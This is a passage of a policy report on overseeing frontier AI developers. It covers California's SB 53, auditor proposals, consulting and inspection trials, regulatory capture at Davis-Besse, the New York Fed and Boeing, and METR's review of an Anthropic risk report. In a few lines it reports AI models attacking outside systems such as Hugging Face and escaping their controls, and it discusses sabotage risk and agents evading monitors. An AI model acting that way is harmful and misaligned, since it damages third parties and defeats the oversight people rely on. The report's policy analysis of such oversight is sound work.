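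The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but did not create an organisation to do it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had been discussing one earlier that month. It would test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That organisation is private, but American law requires most securities brokers to belong to it, and it can fine them or ban them from the business. An AI body without similar legal backing would have to rely on companies choosing to join and accept its results.

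Under Obernolte and Trahan's draft, dated 2 June 2026, licensed outside auditors called "independent verification organizations" would check whether developers complied with the law and whether their plans and protections were adequate. Adequate means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test, which SB 53 does not contain, would be difficult to apply because an auditor would have to compare, say, faster drug discovery with a small and very uncertain chance of a disaster. The draft also contains a section on the "federalization" of state laws on model development, so it might replace SB 53 and the RAISE Act rather than add to them.

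The June text was a discussion draft without a bill number, and nothing indicates that Congress has passed it. By September, OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require developers to accept embedded evaluators.

California has adopted its own version of licensed auditors through two new laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, which set up a state-recognised system for auditing AI, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Connecticut and Virginia already had similar laws.

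The federal government also reviews some models before release, but companies take part voluntarily. Five developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have agreements with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An executive order of 2 June set up a wider voluntary framework. Its contents were still confidential in September, so outsiders could not tell whether a developer had met its standards. That month, ARI (2026), an advocacy group, and more than 20 other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework.

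The government can be much firmer. CSIS reports that on 12 June it used its powers over exports to block anyone who was not an American citizen from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

### What has changed in developers' conduct

SB 53 does not seem to have prompted many companies to write their first safety plan. The number of companies with plans was still twelve in early 2026, after the law had taken effect. According to the law, the major developers had already made such plans standard practice. The law's main effect on them may be to stop them from abandoning their plans altogether, which a voluntary system could not do.

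OpenAI began rewriting its safety plan in the summer of 2026, but Constantin attributes the rewrite to the break-ins, not to the law. The accord is too recent to have had much visible effect. An early sign of its effect would be new provisions on internal audit, since seven of the twelve plans had none in 2025.

SB 53 may have made companies more careful to explain their decisions. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3-Codex set out why the company believed its plan did not require the extra safeguards. SB 53 gave it a legal reason to put that argument in writing, although developers were publishing similar reports before the law existed. The law had little to do with the most important disclosures of 2026. OpenAI revealed the attack on Hugging Face although SB 53 did not require it to, and Anthropic and Meta described similar escapes within days.

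Large developers regularly send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries could show whether companies assess their models before staff rely on them, but they are confidential. The state's first annual reports on critical incidents and on warnings from employees are due on 1 January 2027. Both will combine the information and leave out names. If every developer has applied the same narrow definitions as in the Hugging Face case, the incident report may cover few incidents.

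The best evidence that a plan affected a developer's work comes from OpenAI. In August the company said that its unreleased model Astra had reached a critical threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. Under SB 53, a company could face a penalty for continuing such work without controls that its plan required. But OpenAI had suffered a highly public security failure only weeks earlier, which may have been reason enough to pause. Anthropic's pause that autumn came after the accord, and Amodei described it as voluntary.

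Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began attacking outside systems. A duty to follow a plan helps little if staff raise a danger that the plan does not mention.

California is still working out how to run SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes the law's purpose as letting companies design their own safety practices while the government gains the means to check them. So far, companies have done much more of the design work than the state has done of the checking. More than ten months after the law took effect, the report lists basic choices that will shape how it works, including which companies it should cover, how detailed plans should be and how officials should sort information about incidents. It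 also concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and has to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

### Whether it is too early to set standards

Some critics argue that standards will lock in today's methods before anyone knows whether they work. The Center for Democracy and Technology calls assessing AI systems an open technical and policy problem, and notes that experts disagree about which risks matter most and how they might arise. For example, if a law had required companies to run Anthropic's quick tests for biological risk, they would have had to keep running them long after the tests stopped being informative.

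Defenders of the current laws reply that rules about process can survive such changes. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank usually wary of regulation, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Under SB 53, companies must review their plans every year, and they can replace a bad test without waiting for legislators. A state agency must also recommend each year whether to update the law's main definitions.

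The reply is persuasive about tests, but a company that can easily replace a bad test can just as easily remove a demanding one. Revision can also be slow where it depends on governments or committees. ISO normally reviews a standard every five years, which would bring ISO/IEC 42001 up for review around the end of 2028. Frontier developers will have replaced their models many times by then. The EU's experience also shows that a late technical standard can delay a legal duty that depends on it.

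Waiting to regulate also has drawbacks. In 2024 eight members of Congress urged California's governor to reject SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill than SB 53. They called the bill's concerns "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. The governor vetoed it, and less than two years later OpenAI's models attacked another company.

Legislators could add much of what SB 53 leaves out before the science is settled. Even without a reliable test of biological risk, they could require developers to report when a model breaks into someone else's servers, and to keep a dated record of when testing began and when staff first used the model. They could make those duties strict now and leave the choice of tests open. An inspector could then establish whether a company had tested a model before using it, even if experts still disagreed about which test was best.

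## Do firms keep the practices that on-site advisers teach them?

An on-site adviser can help a company work out how to meet a legal duty to test its models. The best evidence on such advisers comes from randomised trials of management consulting in India and Colombia. In the Indian trial, factories changed much more when consultants stayed to help than when they only left recommendations, and six years later the factories had kept more than half of the improvement. These results may not carry over to AI safety, because the consultants taught practices that made the factories money, and many safety practices cost money.

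### Consultants in Indian weaving plants

In 2008 a team of economists hired Accenture, an international consultancy, to improve the management of cotton-weaving plants near Mumbai. Accenture offered 66 firms free consulting if their senior managers spent a day a week on it (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2010, *Does Management Matter?*). Seventeen firms agreed, so the results apply to owners willing to spend time on the project. The firms were family businesses with about 270 employees on average, and they were poorly managed. Of the plants that later got the most help, 93% recorded quality defects, but only 29% checked the records daily and none had a standard system for acting on them.

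The consultants used a list of 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as servicing machines before they break and keeping track of old stock. They spent a month at each of 20 plants, then gave the managers there a detailed analysis and recommendations. At 14 of the plants, which belonged to 11 randomly chosen firms, the consultants stayed for another four months to help managers carry out the recommendations. Managers at the other six plants got no help carrying them out.

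*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) reports that the plants with four months of help increased their use of the 38 practices by 38 percentage points, while plants that got only the diagnosis and recommendations increased theirs by 12 points. Average use did not change at more than 100 other plants around Mumbai over roughly the same period. According to Innovation Growth Lab, the plants without further help typically didn't adopt the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings.

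The trial therefore comes close to comparing a written report with an adviser who stays. The report may have been more effective than a typical one, because consultants had spent a month at the plant before writing it and gave both groups some light advice afterwards. A public guide for AI developers is not tailored to any one company, so an adviser's advantage over a guide may be larger than 26 points.

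Accenture's consultants scored the plants they had helped, which is a weakness of the trial, but production figures from the plants' own log books also improved. Compared with the plants that got only a diagnosis, output rose by 9.4% and productivity by about 17%, and the researchers estimate that annual profits rose by about $325,000 per plant. The consulting cost about $75,000 per plant at a discount, or $250,000 at the market price, so it would have paid for itself within a year at either price.

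### What the plants kept and dropped

The same consultancy went back in January 2017. The plants that had received four months of help had gone from using 25% of the practices to 60% in 2011, then down to 46%, losing 40% of their gain. The plants that had received only a diagnosis had gone from 28% to 40%, then down to 32%, losing two-thirds of a much smaller gain. After adjusting for where each plant started, the gap between the two groups was about 20 points in both 2011 and 2017. Before the visit, the researchers and consultants had predicted a steeper decline.

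Some practices lasted much better than others. The table counts adoptions at all the plants owned by the firms that got four months of help, including plants where the consultants never worked.

| Practice | Plants that adopted it | Of those, plants that had dropped it by 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Record defects by type | 20 | 0 |
| Service machines before they break | 10 | 0 |
| Have a system for using or disposing of old stock | 15 | 1 |
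| Hold daily meetings on efficiency with the production team | 19 | 3 |
| Monitor defects daily | 16 | 6 |
| Analyse defects and plan what to do about them | 14 | 7 |
| Hold daily meetings about defects | 13 | 7 |
| Display operating procedures for quality supervisors | 11 | 10 |
| Display written procedures for weaving and preparing the looms | 7 | 7 |

Every plant that had started recording defects by type still did so, but half of those that had started analysing defects and acting on them had stopped. Similarly, an AI developer's monitoring software might log safety alerts for years after staff had stopped holding the weekly meeting to review them, and an inspector who asked only for the logs would not notice.

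At the plants that had received help, 59% of dropped practices were lost because a new plant manager arrived. Across all the plants in the study, nearly 30% of dropped practices were lost because the firm's directors had less time for the plant. Firms dropped others because they decided the practices weren't worth the effort. Practices that few plants had used before the trial were also more likely to be dropped, perhaps because a new manager would not have seen them elsewhere.

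The practices also spread within firms. Directors copied them to plants where the consultants had not worked, and by 2017 those plants were using as many of the practices as the plants that had received help. Bloom and colleagues found no control firm that said it had learned from a treatment firm. An adviser who helps one team at an AI developer might therefore improve the work of other teams there, but would probably do little for competitors.

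These results come from only 17 firms, so chance could explain some of the finer differences. All the plants that received help improved while the consultants were involved but had slipped back somewhat by 2017. None kept improving on its own, contrary to what some management theorists would have predicted.

### Cheaper formats in Colombia

The Colombian government wanted to know whether it could get similar results for less money. *Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting* (Iacovone, Maloney and McKenzie, 2020) describes a trial with 159 manufacturers of car parts. All received a two-week diagnosis and an improvement plan. The researchers then randomly divided the firms into three equal groups. The first got no further help, the second got individual consulting, and the third got consulting in groups of three to eight firms.

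| Format | Help after the diagnosis | Cost per plant or firm | Gain over diagnosis alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, at the plant | Four months | $75,000 at a discount | 26 points |
| Colombia, individual | 500 hours | $28,950 | 8 to 10 points |
| Colombia, group | 408 hours | $10,500 | 8 to 10 points |

The Colombian gains were about a third as large as the Indian gain. This comparison is rough, because the Colombian consultants graded firms on a longer list of 141 practices and the firms started from a higher level. Comparing the two Colombian formats is more reliable. Group consulting achieved as much as individual consulting for about a third of the cost, even though fewer firms completed it (36 of the 53 that were offered it, compared with 46 of 53 for individual consulting). A funding problem had delayed the group sessions by more than a year.

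In the longer run, the group format may have done better. *Group Consulting Continues to Benefit Firms after a Decade* (Iacovone, McKenzie and Maloney, 2026) followed the firms through official records. Among those large enough to appear in the government's manufacturing survey, group-format firms had 55% higher annual sales in 2021 and 2022 than firms given only a diagnosis, and 48% higher profits. Surveys in 2018 and 2020 found that group-format firms still used 6 points more of a standard set of management practices. For individual consulting the difference was less than 1 point, though the sample was too small to establish that the two formats differed in effect.

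One reason may be that the firms stayed in touch. A year after the sessions ended, 54% of the firms in the group format still talked to other members occasionally. In later interviews at nine successful firms from both formats, managers said that practices had lasted when the firm built them into its internal systems, for example as performance indicators. As in India, some practices had disappeared when staff left.

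The organisers tried not to put direct competitors in the same group. That would be difficult with frontier developers, because nearly all of them compete. A group of these developers would probably have to keep to subjects on which they already share information, such as how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Consulting doesn't always work. UNSW BusinessThink's *Maximising management consulting* describes another Colombian programme, which aimed to raise productivity and exports at 200 firms. Iacovone and colleagues report that its effects were zero or negative. Lighter consulting for very small businesses in Ghana and Tanzania led owners to adopt new practices, but they gradually gave them up over the next three years.

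### Why staying helps

Tailoring the advice to each plant cannot explain most of the Indian result, because the plants that got no further help also received tailored recommendations. In the other plants, the consultants spent four more months working with managers to set up each procedure and adjust it until employees could carry it out routinely.

The consultants also had to persuade the directors, many of whom were sceptical at first. They often began with the easiest changes in one part of a factory, and when quality improved there, the directors agreed to extend the changes and try harder ones. In Colombia, the researchers asked consultants why firms had not adopted 151 recommended practices. In 58% of cases, the consultants thought the owner wrongly considered the practice unprofitable, and in only 6% they thought the obstacle was a lack of staff or money. They also rated most firms'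 knowledge of how to carry out the practices as poor. Consultants have an interest in believing that their advice is profitable and that clients underrate it, but the later rise in profits suggests they were often right.

An adviser's regular visits also keep managers' attention on the work. The Colombian group sessions mostly took place in hotels and conference rooms, with about one visit a month to each firm's plant. Managers brought photographs of what they had changed since the last session. The group sessions achieved as much as individual consulting at the plant, so regular appointments where someone asks about progress may matter more than having the adviser on site all week.

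An adviser's labour may matter more at an AI developer than it did in Colombia, because the developer's engineers have little time to spare for safety tests. But if the adviser does most of the work, the company may have nobody who can maintain the tests afterwards. The Indian follow-up suggests training several people rather than one manager, automating the tests where possible, and arranging a return visit whenever the person in charge changes.

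### Practices that pay and practices that cost

The Indian weaving plants lost 40% of the gain even though they had a strong financial reason to keep what they had learned. Firms would probably drop a practice faster if it cost them money. The coached birth centres in Uttar Pradesh lost much of their lead within four months, whereas the weaving plants' lead barely changed in six years. Birth attendants may have had less to gain from keeping up the practices, though the two trials differed in many other ways.

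Free safety consultations in the United States offer a closer comparison, because correcting a hazard often costs an employer money. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, pays most of the cost of a consultation programme in each state. *Do Variations in State Consultation Programs Affect Construction Fatality Rates?*, by Gray and Mendeloff, describes the process. An employer, usually with fewer than 250 workers, asks for a visit. The consultant looks for hazards and suggests how to correct them, but cannot impose a fine. The employer must agree to correct any serious hazard, and if it fails to do so, the consultant has to tell OSHA's enforcement staff. That happens only a handful of times a year in roughly 20,000 visits, which suggests that employers nearly always correct the serious hazards that consultants find.

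Whether the visits prevent injuries is much less certain. *A Limited Program Evaluation of OSHA's Consultation Services* (Read, 2017) found that injury rates fell more at workplaces in the programme than nationally, but described the results as preliminary. Employers may ask for help after an unusually bad year, in which case injuries would probably have fallen anyway. A study of manufacturers in Ontario found that consultations had no effect. In Washington State, consultations at construction sites and other temporary workplaces were associated with fewer injury claims before 2017 but more from 2017 to 2021. The state's results for inspectors, who can issue fines, are more consistent.

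Gray and Mendeloff compared construction deaths across all 50 states from 1992 to 2016. States with more consultations had fewer deaths, even after adjusting for inspections, wages, workers' ages and many other factors. At the average level of consultation, the death rate was about 8% lower than would be expected with none. The link was clear only in the 21 states that enforce safety law themselves. The visits alone also seem too few to explain a difference that large, since in recent years consultants have reached only 2% to 3% of construction projects annually. Builders may apply what they learn at one site to their others, or states that pay for more consultations may also protect workers in ways the researchers could not measure.

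Some AI safety practices probably save a company at least as much as they cost. A system that monitors a company's AI agents can catch one deleting a customer's files as well as one trying to evade its controls, and good security keeps a model away from competitors as well as criminals. If an adviser set these up, there is a reasonable chance the company would keep them. But if staff can't use a new model until testers have finished, the company loses days of useful work every time, and it sees no benefit when the tests find nothing. An adviser can shorten the delay by making the tests faster, but cannot remove it.

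American safety consultants can ask employers to make costly changes partly because enforcement staff will hear about a refusal. An adviser at an AI developer could have a similar agreement with a regulator. The company might then restrict what the adviser could see. American employers already limit about half of consultations to particular topics or areas. On construction sites, consultants find an average of 2.2 serious hazards on limited visits and 3.3 when they can inspect the whole site.

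## Do people placed inside a firm to check it stay independent and find what matters?

In the United States, consultants who offer free safety advice rely on colleagues who can inspect a workplace and fine its owner. Such inspections seem to reduce injuries, and banks that get more attention from supervisors take fewer risks. But people stationed inside a firm all year have missed serious dangers or let them pass. Resident inspectors at a nuclear plant overlooked acid that was eating through the reactor's steel lid. Examiners at large banks deferred to the bankers. Boeing employees who worked on behalf of the aviation regulator did not pass on a warning about the 737 MAX. In each case someone inside had the evidence but did not recognise it or could not get anyone in authority to act on it.

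### Inspections chosen at random

Safety inspectors usually go where there has just been an accident or a complaint. As with the free consultations, injuries there might have fallen without a visit. California's safety agency also chose some workplaces at random from industries with high injury rates, which avoids this problem. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen.

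Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%). The cost of injuries, measured by workers' compensation claims, fell by 26%, though the interval runs from 8% to 51%. The inspected firms showed no sign of losing sales or jobs, or of closing more often.

The study falls slightly short of a randomised trial. The researchers did not know which workplaces had been in the draw but were not selected, so they picked comparison firms from the same industry and region, according to the Department of Labor's review of the research, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. The department therefore rates the causal evidence as moderate, although injury trends in the two groups were similar before the inspections.

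The same researchers later studied a federal programme that used a true lottery to choose which workplaces to inspect, among those with two to four times the average injury rate. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports a weaker effect. Across 13,251 workplaces, an inspection reduced serious injuries by about 4% over four years, and chance could explain the difference (p = 0.07). That estimate is conservative, because within three years inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces the lottery had not chosen. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) puts the effect at 9% over five years, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection. An inspection cost the government about $3,400, so each serious injury avoided cost it between $1,400 and $4,300.

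Johnson and colleagues estimate that inspectors could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by going to the workplaces where a visit was likely to help most. Choosing where to send checkers matters for any scheme that has few qualified ones, and AI evaluation is likely to have few for some time.

These were short visits by inspectors who could issue fines, and the visits mostly concerned well-understood hazards such as unguarded machines. The studies cannot separate the effect of the visit from that of the penalty. Nobody has run a similar trial of keeping an inspector on site all year to prevent a rare disaster, so the evidence on permanent presence comes mainly from investigations of failures. Such investigations seldom cover disasters that an inspector prevented.

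### Resident inspectors and the hole at Davis-Besse

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began placing resident inspectors at American nuclear plants as a trial in 1974, and it now keeps at least two at every operating plant. Federal rules require the owner to give them an office and immediate access to the site. They watch repairs, test whether safety equipment is ready and read the company's own reports of problems. An inspector cannot close a reactor alone, but the commission can. The inspectors usually live nearby, and NRC (2022) guidance discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees and requires them to disclose any existing relationships.

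In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked from a cracked tube and corroded through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which was never meant to hold the pressure, kept the water in. If the lining had burst and the back-up systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the lid could have lasted another two to 13 months.

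The corrosion had gone on for at least four years, and the clues were not subtle. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the audit office of Congress, describes several:

- After a repair in 1999, the reactor still lost 0.15 to 0.25 gallons of water a minute that nobody could account for, compared with about 0.06 in earlier years.
- Staff had to clean acid off the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Before 1998 the coolers had seldom needed cleaning.
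- Filters on the radiation monitors, which normally lasted a month, kept clogging with acid, and from 1999 they also collected fine particles of rust.
- In 2000 the company photographed rust-coloured deposits on the lid itself.

The resident inspectors knew about nearly all of this. GAO found that they did not realise acid and rust could be signs that the lid was corroding. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* adds that none of the inspectors its investigators interviewed had received training on this kind of corrosion. The senior resident heard about the deposits in 2000 but did not tell his supervisor, because he remembered them as harmless white crystals and expected the company to clean them up. Others at the NRC had seen tests in which leaking acid corroded steel at about four inches a year, but the inspectors' observations never reached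 anyone who could connect them with those results.

Meeting the formal limits was falsely reassuring. The NRC allowed up to one gallon a minute of unexplained leakage, and the leak that made the hole was probably about a fortieth of that. From 2000, new rules also kept minor matters out of inspection reports, so the leakage no longer appeared in them.

The company always had a plausible explanation. It first blamed a faulty valve, but the leakage stayed high after the repair. It then blamed the joints above the lid, though its own inspection in 1999 had found none of them leaking. The NRC regarded the company as a good performer and so inspected it less, which made the plant more likely to keep its good rating. In 1999 inspectors spent 1,422 hours at Davis-Besse, compared with an average of 2,558 at single-reactor plants in the region, and for about a year the plant had one resident inspector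 rather than two.

The same senior resident had carried out a special inspection in 1999, after acid damaged a valve, and the NRC cited the company for a violation, so he doesn't seem to have been protecting the company. He seems to have trusted its repairs afterwards, and he lacked the knowledge that would have made him suspicious.

The hole was discovered because specialists elsewhere asked for a particular test. After another plant found dangerous cracks in 2001, the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait until the end of March. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant, then agreed to mid-February, even though its own estimate of the risk exceeded the level it normally accepts. During the talks, the company showed officials still images of clean tubes but not its video of heavy deposits. Workers noticed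 the hole when a tube they were repairing tipped to one side.

One well-chosen request had therefore uncovered something that two people on site for years had missed. An embedded evaluator at an AI company could likewise overlook an odd pattern in the company's records, unless colleagues who know what has gone wrong at other developers also look at them.

### Examiners inside large banks

Federal regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest American banks year-round. The examiners can read confidential records, rate a bank's management and require the bank to correct problems. After the 2008 financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more beforehand.

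Beim interviewed dozens of New York Fed employees and completed a confidential 27-page report in 2009. Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014) says he found that examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors and that managers used layers of review to water down findings. Many supervisors were reluctant to press the banks for changes. Some interviewees blamed the inexperience and low confidence of the staff who dealt with the banks, according to CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014). One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the [regulatory] capture set in."

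Beim recommended hiring expert examiners who were willing to speak up. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed, and she lost her job after seven months. She had secretly recorded meetings, and journalists published excerpts in 2014. In one, a senior supervisor calls a Goldman transaction "legal but shady", and the team then discusses how hard to press the bank about it.

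Segarra says the New York Fed fired her for following Beim's recommendations. CU Times' *N.Y. Fed Report Stirs Corporate CU Failures* (2014) reports that the Fed strongly denies that its culture had stayed the same. A judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds, so no court has tested her account. The recordings come from one employee in a dispute with her employer, but they fit what dozens of her colleagues had told Beim.

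Neither Beim nor Segarra could establish whether the banks would have behaved worse without examiners. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) has better evidence. The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and supervisors spend more hours on the largest banks in each one than the banks' size, complexity and risk would explain. A bank might be the largest in a rural district but only the tenth largest if it were based in New York. The researchers matched top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts.

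Banks that got more attention from supervisors made less risky loans, had steadier results and suffered less when the industry did badly. They did not grow more slowly or earn less. All three researchers worked at the New York Fed, which had an interest in the answer, but the comparison is sensible. It measures the hours supervisors spent, not whether they were based at the bank. The findings probably apply better to medium-sized banks than to the largest, such as Goldman Sachs, which have few comparable banks to match them with.

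Beim's findings and the matched comparison are compatible. An examiner who is too deferential to confront a bank may still make it more careful, because someone will read its loan files. The extra hours seem to reduce ordinary risks. The deference Beim described would do most harm when an examiner had to tell a powerful bank to stop something profitable.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

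The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturers' employees approve designs on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, and they reported to it directly. Since 2009 Boeing has managed its own, through a unit to which the FAA delegates authority. At the time of the 737 MAX investigations, the unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw it. Boeing paid the members, who also had a duty to the FAA.

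Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. The US House Transportation Committee's final report on the aircraft, published in September 2020, describes how warnings about MCAS failed to reach the FAA.

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but neither they nor Boeing's managers told the agency. The next year Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed. The Transportation Department's inspector general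 concluded in 2021 that FAA engineers did not fully understand the software until after the first crash.

In a 2016 internal survey at Boeing, 39% of the employees who responded reported undue pressure in their work for the FAA, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Making these employees more independent might not have been enough, because the committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing and overruled their own specialists, who wanted better protection for the 737 MAX's rudder cables in case an engine broke apart.

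Delegation had looked successful until the first 737 MAX crash. In the nine years before it, large American airlines had lost only one passenger in an accident. The FAA also could not have checked every routine detail itself. But the arrangement was weakest on questions where an honest answer could hurt Boeing most. AI companies face a similar problem with the internal teams that the White House Accord asks them to set up, because those teams will check the company they work for.

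### Four routes to capture, and the safeguards against them

A checker is captured when it drifts towards the interests or outlook of the firm it checks. This can happen without bribery, or even a conscious decision to go easy on the firm. The three cases suggest four ways capture can happen, though missing knowledge contributed at least as much as capture to what happened at Davis-Besse.

| Route | Example | Safeguards tried |
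|---|---|---|
| The checker comes to share the firm's outlook | New York Fed supervisors who deferred to banks | Rotation, limits on socialising |
| The checker depends on the firm for information | NRC inspectors who accepted explanations for the leak | Second teams, direct access to raw evidence |
| The checker's career depends on pleasing the firm | Boeing employees who feared reporting pressure | Separate reporting lines, a ban on moving straight to the firm |
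| Superiors do not act on findings | FAA managers who overruled specialists | Formal channels for dissent |

Rotation is the traditional remedy for a shared outlook, but its benefit is largely unproven. The NRC once moved its resident inspectors on after five years. It raised the limit to seven years in 1998 because of budget constraints (NRC, 1998), and to ten in September 2025 because it had trouble filling the posts (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2025). Neither reason concerns how long an inspector stays objective. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), which had criticised the agency's inconsistent guidance on the subject, reports that NRC staff concluded other safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity.

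If capture can set in within three weeks, as Beim's interviewee believed, a term limit measured in years will not prevent it. Moving inspectors can also leave a plant short of them. Davis-Besse had only one resident inspector for a year because the senior resident had transferred to another plant and the NRC was slow to replace him. The symptoms of the leak got much worse that year. A newcomer may notice problems that a long-serving inspector has come to accept, but will not know what has changed, such as that the air coolers used to stay clean.

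**Second teams** can offer a new perspective without replacing the inspector who knows the site. The NRC sends regional specialists to each plant and has its residents inspect other plants, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sends visitors from other companies. At Davis-Besse, the regional specialists also failed. One of them watched tests on the reactor lid in 2000, the same week the company filmed heavy deposits there. The specialist later did not recall seeing any. A second team helps if it knows something the first does not, or looks at different evidence. There seems to be no study comparing similar plants with and without such teams.

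The NRC is now reducing its use of visiting inspectors. NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposed changes that, with others already approved, would cut direct inspection hours by 38%, and the commissioners agreed in March 2026. Under NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), a team of engineers will visit every three years instead of annually, and residents will take over some of the specialists' work. The agency's staff point out that emergency shutdowns have fallen by about half since the early 2000s, and events that could have led to a serious accident by about 60%. Those are real improvements, but residents may now stay longer at one plant while fewer outsiders come to check what they have missed. The NRC has also misjudged a plant before, when it thought Davis-Besse was doing well.

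Access to raw evidence more directly reduces inspectors' dependence on the firm. The NRC's task force believed the agency might have found the damage a few months earlier if it had known what the company's videos and records showed. An evaluator at an AI company faces the same choice between reading a summary of the test results and opening the logs.

**Separate reporting lines** are meant to protect the checker's career. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve each employee who acts for it at a large manufacturer, gave those employees advisers at the agency and banned managers from interfering with their work. Boeing also reorganised the unit where these employees work. In February 2024, an expert panel required by Congress reported that the new structure left fewer opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still affect employees' pay and chances of being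 laid off. The panel relied on documents, surveys and interviews, which provide evidence about pressure but cannot show whether employees now report more problems.

Government examiners are not paid by the banks they examine, but they may hope to work there later. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before joining a bank they have just examined. It is unclear whether the hope of a job makes examiners lenient. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more regulators left for private employers in periods of tough enforcement. Banks may value people who understand strict rules, in which case a reputation for rigour would help an examiner's career.

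**Channels for dissent** let checkers take a disagreement above their superior. NRC employees can formally object to a decision and get a written answer. One employee objected to a part of the 2026 inspection changes that would alter how the agency decides whether a problem is serious enough to document. Senior staff sent the objection and their response to the commissioners but kept both from the public, and the commissioners approved the change. The NRC Office of the Inspector General also investigated a complaint that a supervisor had suppressed inspectors' findings at nuclear plants. It did not substantiate the complaint, and it found cases in which the supervisor had come to agree with the inspector.

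Such channels ensure that someone senior sees an objection, but they can't make that person act on it. Secrecy makes inaction easier. Bank examiners' findings are confidential by law, and Beim's criticisms attracted little public attention until Segarra's dispute five years later. Publishing findings would let outsiders press for action, provided the firm can't remove the most important ones first.

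## What have outsiders working inside AI companies seen, reported and changed?

Outside evaluators have published conclusions less favourable to AI developers than the developers' own reports. In 2026 METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument about one kind of risk. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic let METR publish both conclusions but removed most of the best evidence for the estimate. The known effects on developers' conduct are still modest, partly because most agreements letting evaluators work inside developers date from autumn 2026.

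### A survey of 16 employees

In its early reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR relied on material the company sent. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that later led to a catastrophe. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what the public version left out. They still had to take many of the company's answers on trust, and a developer that wanted to mislead them might have succeeded.

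In May 2026 METR criticised a section of Anthropic's February risk report on models that could automate scientific research, including AI research. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace even an entry-level researcher. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability were no longer informative because the model did too well on them, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

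METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes several problems with that survey. The most important question was whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. Someone who chose it might have thought the chance was 1%, or as high as 49%, which would still be concerning.

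Five of the 16 employees did not choose "unlikely" at first. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify what they had meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also thought the survey's title and wording might have nudged staff to play down the model's abilities. It added that people often misjudge how AI affects their work, as its own experiments with programmers had shown.

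METR's other main objection was to the argument itself, because ruling out full automation did not rule out the danger. Even if a model can't replace researchers completely, it could run all the experiments while people decide what to study, and AI progress could still speed up enormously.

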